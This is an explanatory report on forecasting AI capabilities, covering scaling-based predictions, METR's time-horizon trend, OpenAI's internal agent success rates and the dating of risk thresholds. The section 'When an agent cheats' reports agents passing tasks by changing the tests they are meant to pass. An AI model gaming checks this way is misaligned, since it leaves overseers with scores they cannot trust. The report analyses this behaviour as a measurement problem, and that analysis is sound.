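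They also tried APPS, a harder programming test where the largest Llama 2 model solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has only 70 billion, so the forecast has not been checked.

The method may not work for agents, for two reasons. An agent may have to combine many skills, and Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one task would then be less effective. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can also raise planning scores without changing pretraining loss, in which case a threshold measured in that loss would be wrong.

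### Signs during training

Developers would like to know early in a training run whether the model will use tools well. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, compared six training set-ups, each on models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. The set-ups combined three ways of filtering the training text with two schedules for reducing the size of updates to the model's weights.

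The researchers began with 42 ordinary tests as possible proxies for tool use. They gave a test more weight if models that did well on it also tended to use tools well, and also if its scores depended more on the training data than on chance differences between runs. They used the weighted scores of partly trained models to rank the six set-ups. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on examples of function calls and gave it two tests of tool use.

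Six set-ups make 15 pairs, so random guessing would put about seven or eight in the wrong order. At the end of pretraining, the weighted scores got zero to two pairs wrong. After a seventh of the training, they got three wrong for the larger models and five for the smaller ones. The early result for the larger models is better than it looks, because all three errors were ties. The two schedules gave identical scores at that stage, so no test could have separated them.

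That helps a developer choose between recipes, but a ranking doesn't show when an ability will appear or how good the best recipe will be. The larger models' weighted scores were only about four points higher than the smaller models', but on one tool-use test the larger models scored between 56 and 60, compared with 22 to 24 for the smaller ones. Someone who had tested only the small models could have picked the best recipe without knowing that tool-use scores would rise this much.

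*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looks for warnings inside the model instead. It tracks the ability to continue a repeated random sequence in five series of small Pythia models. Before a model can copy like this, part of the network has to learn to attend to the previous token. After about 1 billion tokens of training, that part was about ten times as strong as at the start, but the model could still hardly copy. It could copy by the next saved version, at about 2 billion tokens. The warning came only shortly before the ability, and the researchers knew what to look for only because others had already worked out how copying works.

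### Six forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six versions of the forecasting method. Each version started from either training computation or release date, then predicted the test score directly or through one of two general measures. These measures were Ruan and colleagues' first underlying score and an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

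For the backtest, they ordered 38 models by release date and split them into four groups. They fitted each method to the earlier models, then predicted how the leading models in the next group would score on six ordinary tests. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, with large misses counting for more.

| Route to the test score | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
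|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first underlying score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably predicted well because it reflects better training methods as well as larger budgets. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the table is weak evidence about errors over a year or more. For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict a model's Elo rating, then used that rating to predict its performance. They chose Elo because many leading models lacked the other test results.

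Their main target was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in software projects. An agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The researchers ran 17 models in a simple harness and also collected the best published results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in their harness and 62.2% in the best public one. By January 2026, they predicted, leading models would solve 54% with a simple harness and 87% with a strong one. (Another passage in the paper gives 55% and 85%.)

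Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The higher forecast was about six points too high, which is less than the typical error in the backtest and much closer than assuming that scores would stay at 62%. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method did not account for models that reason for longer. The lower forecast is harder to check because it assumed a harness without that extra reasoning, and by 2026 the leading models routinely reasoned at length.

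Flaws in the benchmark make this success less impressive. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no correct solution could pass those tests, an agent that solved everything else would score about 84%, which is below the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model could exceed 84% by remembering the expected answers. In September 2026 Epoch AI rated the benchmark flawed.

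The forecast may have come close partly because two errors cancelled out. Reasoning models improved faster than the older trend implied, but flawed tests held scores down. So a forecaster can predict a benchmark score quite well without learning much about how many real faults an agent could fix.

Forecast dates can also depend heavily on elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% around March 2026 with a strong harness, but not until January 2028 with a simple one. On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research engineering, their best guess for matching the expert baseline was December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033.

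### Ceilings and cheaper tests

A developer planning a model may want to know the best score it could reasonably reach on a given budget. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using thousands of open models, including many that other groups had trained further after pretraining. For each of six tests, they drew an S-shaped curve showing the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining computation should fall below. They then checked the curves against models from the following three months.

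On four of the tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%. The study did not claim to predict the scores themselves to within 2%. A boundary set far too high would also do well on this check, because 100% of the models would fall below it, only two points from the target. Averaged over all six tests, the S-curve missed its target by 2.2 points, and a flat line that ignored computation missed by 3.6. The new models used amounts of computation within the range covered by the older ones, so the result doesn't show that the boundary would hold for a much larger model.

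In mathematics the boundary kept rising, and more new models exceeded it than expected. The obvious explanation is better training after pretraining, since a program can check mathematical answers. If so, these boundaries will be least stable for the abilities that developers are working hardest to improve with RL.

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, addressed the narrower problem of predicting a model's scores on agent benchmarks without the expense of running them. Running an agent on all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some tests cost more. The researchers chose a small set of ordinary questions, such as programming exercises and requests to follow exact instructions, whose results best matched models' scores on four agent benchmarks. With 14 models, they repeatedly left one out, fitted the method to the other 13 and predicted the missing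 model's agent score. The average error was under four percentage points, and the questions cost less than 1% as much to run as the full benchmarks.

Choosing from about 60,000 candidate questions with only 14 models would produce many matches by chance, so the test on left-out models matters. But for every model except the strongest, the other 13 included at least one better model. PACE therefore mostly estimates scores within the range of known results. A developer could use it to estimate cheaply how well a model will do as an agent, but only after training it.

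### Why the conversion fails

Even when loss falls as predicted, it can be a poor guide to scores on a particular test. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined models from two earlier studies and found no predictable relationship between loss and scores in most cases. Some scores rose and then fell, some had no trend, and others jumped. Changing the training text or the text used to measure loss could change the relationship, and a pattern that held in one set-up could disappear in another. Better measurement might solve some of these problems, according to the paper.

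In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 20% to 30%, but raises that of a tempting wrong option from 15% to 40%. Its loss on the right answer has improved, yet it now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the wrong options' probabilities too.

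These results most weaken the case for forecasts based on loss. Ruan et al. and Pimpale et al. instead used results from other tests or people's preferences, which already reflect much of what a model learned from its training text. That probably explains part of their success, but their forecasts can still fail when developers change how models are trained.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives an example of such a failure. Once every leading model passes a test, the S-curve flattens again at the top. The researchers therefore had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions, and used its judgements to estimate how the models would do on harder questions. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error of these estimates was 0.26, compared with 1.37 when assuming that each new model was as good as the average older one.

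The same method failed in mathematics when the researchers calibrated it on models from late 2024 and applied it to the first reasoning models of early 2025. It underestimated all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. The average squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three non-reasoning models from the same months. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge only roughly halved the error. The judge could not learn from the late-2024 models what a correct solution by a much stronger kind of model looks like.

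### What each method can predict

The methods differ mainly in what a forecaster needs before using them.

| Method | What it can predict | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Index and S-curve (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | The overall trend, and the next model's score on a known test | Several models that have begun to succeed on the test |
| Underlying scores (Ruan and colleagues) | A model's score on a known test | The model's results on ordinary tests, or a forecast of them |
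| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | The loss at which scores on a known test will start to rise | Training examples for the task |
| Weighted proxy tests (Zhang, Yan and colleagues) | Which training set-up will do best on a known test | Partly trained models to compare |
| Release date and Elo rating (Pimpale and colleagues) | Leading scores on a known test, perhaps a year ahead | Existing scores from comparable harnesses |
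| Boundary for a given budget (Zhang, Jin and colleagues) | The highest score that is likely on a known test | Many models with similar computation |
| Cheaper questions (Song and colleagues) | An existing model's score on a known agent test | The trained model |

The error in a forecast date depends heavily on where the threshold lies on the curve. If the threshold is a score of 50% and ability grows by 0.55 units a year, an eight-point error in the score shifts the date by about three and a half months on the gentle curve in the first example and by less than two months on the steep one. For a test on which the best model still scores 1%, the choice of curve alone moved the date by two years.

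Fine-tuning can reduce that second kind of uncertainty. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for large pretraining runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a prediction made with a quarter of the necessary computation gives about 18 months' notice, and one made with half gives about nine. This would be enough time to prepare some safeguards if the ability comes from more pretraining and not from a new method.

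None of these methods can predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. Fine-tuning comes closest, because it needs examples of the task but hardly any successes by existing models. Snell and colleagues often got useful results from a few hundred examples. A safety team could write that many for an ability it was worried about and look for early signs in today's models. For a long cyberattack or a month of independent research, though, even a few hundred good examples would be expensive to produce, and the cyberattack examples would be dangerous to keep.

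## What does the trend in task length predict, and does it hold for real work?

Forecasters who want a single trend to extrapolate often use METR's time horizon because it measures an agent's ability in hours of human work. The 50% horizon of the leading models rose from about four minutes in March 2023 to at least 16 hours in early 2026. But agents inside OpenAI and Google succeed much less often on jobs of the same nominal length, so forecasts that apply the trend directly to real work will probably be too optimistic.

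### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. To measure it, METR first hires programmers to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The shortest tasks, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language, take seconds. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) describes one of the longer tasks, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing code for a graphics processor, which takes people about eight hours.

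METR then has each model attempt the same tasks as an agent, and software scores the results. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, σ is the S-shaped function, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives 50%. The last step is to read off the task length where the curve crosses the chosen success rate, as Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains. The 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/β), so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

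For Claude Opus 4.5, METR found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These values imply a very flat curve, with a β of about 0.41. Near the middle of the curve, doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about ten percentage points. The curve gives Opus 4.5 about a 43% chance on an eight-hour task, not much worse than on a five-hour one. If METR's measured success rates are ten points too high or too low, the 50% horizon will be wrong by a factor of about two.

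A 16-hour horizon measures how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. It applies only to the kinds of task in METR's suite, which are mostly software. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that a model with a 16-hour horizon may still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. He also objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that METR has no data showing how long a task models can complete 95% or 99% of the time.

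### From four minutes to sixteen hours

The rounded horizons below come from Lee, except for the last one, which comes from METR. The range in brackets is METR's confidence interval.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
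| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on which models a forecaster includes. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. METR published doubling times for three periods.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
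|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

At the slowest of these rates, a 16-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 58 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work. At the fastest, it would grow to about 275 hours, or nearly seven weeks. Which forecast is closer depends largely on whether the speed-up from reinforcement learning lasts.

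Part of the faster growth may come from the way METR converts human time into difficulty. Its formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but stays close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

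GPT-4 and o1 lie near the two ends of this easy stretch, so models probably improved less between March 2023 and December 2024 than their horizons suggest. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose 18-fold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months. The easy stretch can't explain this later growth, because all of it was above 30 minutes.

### Too few long tasks

A time-horizon estimate is reliable only if the test suite includes enough tasks of about that length. METR reported in February 2026 that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and Lee puts the hardest tasks in the suite he examined at about 30 hours. To place an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so the interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours.

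METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. Mythos Preview's task length is also hard to estimate. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports METR's warning that measurements around 16 hours are noisy. A forecaster therefore shouldn't read much into the difference between the two models' estimates.

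Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task (a working month) costs at least $8,000. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to spend several weeks on a test, since some would have to leave their jobs.

### How long does a person take?

METR's figures for how long tasks take people are uncertain too. Some programmers fail a task, others work at very different speeds, and METR had to estimate the time for tasks nobody completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon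 of 16 hours could really be 7 or 37 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, because an error that halves every recorded time also halves every horizon and leaves the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error changed with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger programmers. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

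Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is close to worthless, partly because METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. The recalculation largely answers this objection for the growth rate, but not for the horizons themselves. Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic. This is harder to answer, and METR had listed many of the problems itself. Software scores every task, the agent never has to work with or compete against other agents, and very few tasks punish mistakes. An agent repairing a real billing program may have to ask a colleague which tax rule applies, and it may not get a second chance if it sends out wrong invoices.

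### When an agent cheats

Because it scores tasks automatically, METR also has to decide how to score attempts in which an agent cheats, for example by changing the tests it is supposed to pass. METR gives three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how those attempts are scored.

The way cheating is counted can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model completes 10 of 30 long tasks honestly, cheats on 10 and fails the other 10. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if it counts as success and 50% if METR leaves those attempts out. On a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.5, going from 33% to 67% would lengthen the horizon more than tenfold, about as much as a year of progress at the recent pace. Counting cheating as failure is the right choice for someone who wants to know what a model can safely do unsupervised, but it can underestimate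 the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Nobody can distinguish exponential growth from the early part of an S-curve just by looking at the data. Ge and colleagues (2026) proposed an S-curve as an alternative explanation of METR's series. The usual form is

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the highest horizon that models will ever reach, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the turning point. Long before t₀ the horizon grows almost exponentially. At t₀ it has reached exactly half its ceiling, and from then on growth slows.

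This lets us check the idea against later models. If growth had already passed its turning point when Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, the ceiling could be no higher than about 9 hours 40 minutes. METR's central estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, 12 and 16 hours, are above that. But the interval for Opus 4.6 starts below it, at 5 hours, and the Mythos Preview estimate is noisy, so these results make an early levelling-off unlikely without ruling it out. A curve with a ceiling of several months would fit the data so far about as well as an exponential, and would give similar forecasts until horizons came much closer to that ceiling.

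### METR's update of November 2026

METR's November update is better evidence because it added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, states that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It is therefore hard to argue that growth on tasks software can check had levelled off by late 2026.

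The update also included work that requires judgement, and the models did worse on it. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even so, models are getting better at designing tests. A year earlier, METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can pass METR's bar and still not be worth using. There is no time horizon for this kind of work, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for tasks whose results are hard to check.

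The contrast fits the evidence that reinforcement learning drove much of the progress. Epoch AI had warned that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. A forecaster can extend METR's trend to long programming tasks with some confidence, but has little basis for extending it to choosing a research direction.

### What agents complete inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, estimates how often agents completed, without help, tasks that OpenAI's own researchers gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

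These are large gains in seven months, but the rates are much lower than METR's results suggest. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours. From that figure and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, METR's formula implies that Mythos Preview would complete about 85% of tasks in the middle of OpenAI's shorter range and 74% in the middle of the longer one. OpenAI's agents completed 46% and 35%, even though by October they could use newer models.

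METR's formula can also turn OpenAI's success rates into approximate horizons. The estimates below come from drawing METR's curve through the two success rates for each month, with each range represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Horizon estimated from OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
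| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% estimate is much less certain because it requires extending the curve far below two hours. If it is roughly right, agents became much more likely to finish long jobs but hardly more reliable on short ones, so a company that wants to stop checking its agents' work would have seen little progress.

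*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that employees may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. This could bias the trend in either direction. If researchers learn what agents are good at and stop giving them hopeless jobs, the success rate rises without any improvement in the model. Some of the improvement is hidden if researchers come to trust agents and give them vaguer and harder jobs of the same length. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, though those tasks are less like real work.

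The type of work seems to matter at least as much as its length. OpenAI's report and press accounts of it give these rates of unaided success:

| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

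TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates for broader categories between August and October. Agents completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure. Task length may explain some of these differences, for example if monitoring jobs tend to be short. But a person can spend hours watching a training run while making very few decisions, so human time is a poor measure of how many decisions an agent has to get right.

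Agents did far worse on code that runs a model (the 25% at the bottom of the table) than on explanations written for a colleague, even though the code is easier to test. This doesn't fit well with the view that agents do best wherever software can check the result. Perhaps the important tests require running the whole system under heavy use, which an agent can't easily arrange. A forecaster should ask whether an agent can check its work during the task, since it may not help much that a program could check it in principle.

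### Is the real horizon thirty times shorter?

Naam uses the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly misrepresents what agents can do. He puts the 80% horizon on internal work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He estimates that the benchmark horizon is 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest.

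Naam estimated the benchmark horizons in these comparisons from ECI scores, using a rule of thumb that five extra points double the 80% horizon; METR did not measure them. For OpenAI, a ratio of 33 corresponds to a benchmark horizon of nearly nine hours, more than twice the longest 80% horizon he reports from METR's chart, which is four hours for Mythos Preview. If the four-hour figure is used instead, the ratio for OpenAI falls to 15. That is probably too low, because it compares an older model's benchmark result with newer models at work, but the drop shows how much the headline ratio depends on extrapolation.

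Part of the gap may arise because METR's times are for skilled programmers who may be new to the particular problem, while a researcher at OpenAI may know the code well. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. If so, a job that takes such a researcher 16 minutes could take one of METR's testers 160 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Ten is the top of that estimate, so the remaining gap is probably larger. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had also predicted that real work would lag behind benchmarks, as Naam acknowledges.

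When success rates fall slowly with task length, the gap between two agents also looks larger as a ratio of horizons than as a difference in success rates. By METR's formula, OpenAI's agents completed a little over half as many two-to-four-hour tasks as Mythos Preview's benchmark results would imply. That is a serious shortfall, but the 15-fold difference in 80% horizons makes it sound larger. Fithian's result shows that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. If the same is true of work inside companies, the difference between Google's 9-minute horizon and OpenAI's 16-minute horizon may mean very little.

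Naam is right that nobody should use a benchmark horizon to estimate how long an agent can work unsupervised in a company. His claim that the gap between the two keeps widening is weaker, because it is based on four months of data from one company whose researchers were free to change what they delegated. My rough estimate from OpenAI's figures supports this claim at the 80% horizon, but much less at the 50% horizon.

 

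### Other tests on real work

Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores. This is good evidence that a model can score high on general benchmarks and still be unable to replace an employee. The result is less useful for forecasting, because there is no trend to extend when every model fails.

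An agent can also be valuable without meeting that standard. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers to choose between its newest internal model and a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024, and all but one preferred the newest model. They work for the company that makes it, but they also see its mistakes every day. A researcher who can correct an agent halfway through a job benefits from work that OpenAI's figures don't count as unaided success.

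METR has tried comparing agents with people by cost instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed now takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

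Six models started from a record set in March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work at the $150 an hour that METR assumed.

The estimate is very uncertain, but 22 hours is far longer than the 16 minutes that Naam calculated for OpenAI. The two figures measure different things, since an expenditure horizon doesn't require an agent to succeed 80% of the time. The speedrun also has an unusually clear goal, and an agent can time each attempt to see whether it has improved. METR's trend is most likely to hold for real projects like this, where an agent can measure its own progress and a failed attempt does little harm.

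## Why is the date of crossing a threshold hard to predict, and how have forecasts fared?

Calculating the date of crossing a threshold from METR's trend takes one line of arithmetic, but small changes in the inputs can move that date by a year. OpenAI and Anthropic don't set their thresholds in hours of human work, and in 2026 each found it hard to say whether its models had already crossed one.

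### From a working week to a working month

Suppose the threshold is a 50% horizon of one working month, meaning a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 167 hours. In spring 2026 the leading model on METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. Reaching 167 hours would take log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. That is 12 months if a doubling takes 3.6 months, as METR's recent data suggest, and 24 months if it takes seven, the average since 2019. METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, which widens the range to between about 6 months (from 55 hours at the faster pace) and about 30 months (from 8.5 hours at the slower pace).

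METR's November update makes a second forecast possible. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 40 hours, reaching the threshold takes another 2.1 doublings, which is 7 months in the fast forecast and 14 in the slow one. METR plots models by release date, so the count should start from Astra's launch on 3 September, not from METR's publication eleven weeks later. That gives April or November 2027. The earlier calculation gave spring 2027 or spring 2028, so the fast forecast has hardly changed, while the slow one has moved about half a year earlier because growth was faster than it assumed.

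Even if the starting point were known exactly, the date would be uncertain because the growth rate is. METR estimated in January that the horizons of models released since 2023 double every 107 to 161 days, so 3.4 doublings could take from 12 to 18 months. An error in the starting horizon shifts every forecast date by the same amount, but an error in the growth rate shifts the date more the further away the threshold is.

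The date also depends on choices unrelated to progress. The table shows how far some of these choices would move the date, assuming each changes the horizon as it did for the model named.

| Choice | Effect on the horizon | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling | Shift at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% (Mythos Preview) | 4 times shorter | 7 months later | 14 months later |
| 80% success instead of 50% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 11 times shorter | 12 months later | 24 months later |
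| New software for running the agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 34% longer | 1.5 months earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New set of tasks (GPT-5) | 55% longer | 2 months earlier | 4 months earlier |
| Correction of a modelling mistake (largest effect on recent models) | 20% shorter | 1 month later | 2 months later |

The first two rows matter most to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. The correction comes from METR (2026), which warned in March that, as models solved more of its tasks, its results were becoming more sensitive to such choices. The harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, had a small effect in METR's comparison, but Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that it can matter far more. A harness that doubled the time horizon would bring the date of crossing a threshold forward by one doubling time.

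A company can also cross a threshold before outsiders could know. METR publishes horizons only for public models, sometimes long after their release. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. If a company's best internal model is one doubling ahead of the best public one, it reaches a horizon of one working month 3.6 months before METR could report it. This delay matters to a government that wants safeguards in place when a company starts using a model internally.

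A working month may also be a different kind of threshold from a working day. METR counts only tasks that people can't easily split up, so it would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Few month-long software projects are that hard to split up, and METR researcher Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suspects that many are bundles of shorter tasks. In the extreme case, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this will fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if she is even partly right, counting doublings will predict too late a date for very long projects.

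### When is a model "Critical"?

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model could do. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the first model it launched under that label. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model.

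The two designations came about seven months apart, or just under two doublings at METR's recent pace. But models may not have needed seven months to get from one level to the other. OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, so GPT-5.3-Codex may not have met the definition. Astra may not have become more capable between 7 August and 1 September either, since OpenAI may only have become surer of its assessment. To predict these dates, a forecaster would have needed to know how capable the models would be, how cautious OpenAI would be, and when it would finish testing.

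According to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement. The 2025 framework set the High threshold at a model as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a highly capable mid-career engineer would have been in 2024. OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers whether they would rather have its newest model or such an engineer, a question that is very close to this definition and that nobody can answer from a benchmark curve.

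### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an Anthropic threshold that is crossed when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had substantially sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied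 a factor of 1.97.

Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, partly because it relied on a small, coarse survey of how staff used the models.

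The best evidence on the question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

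Much of the public case rests on Anthropic's version of the ECI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and have gained about 29 points a year since. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

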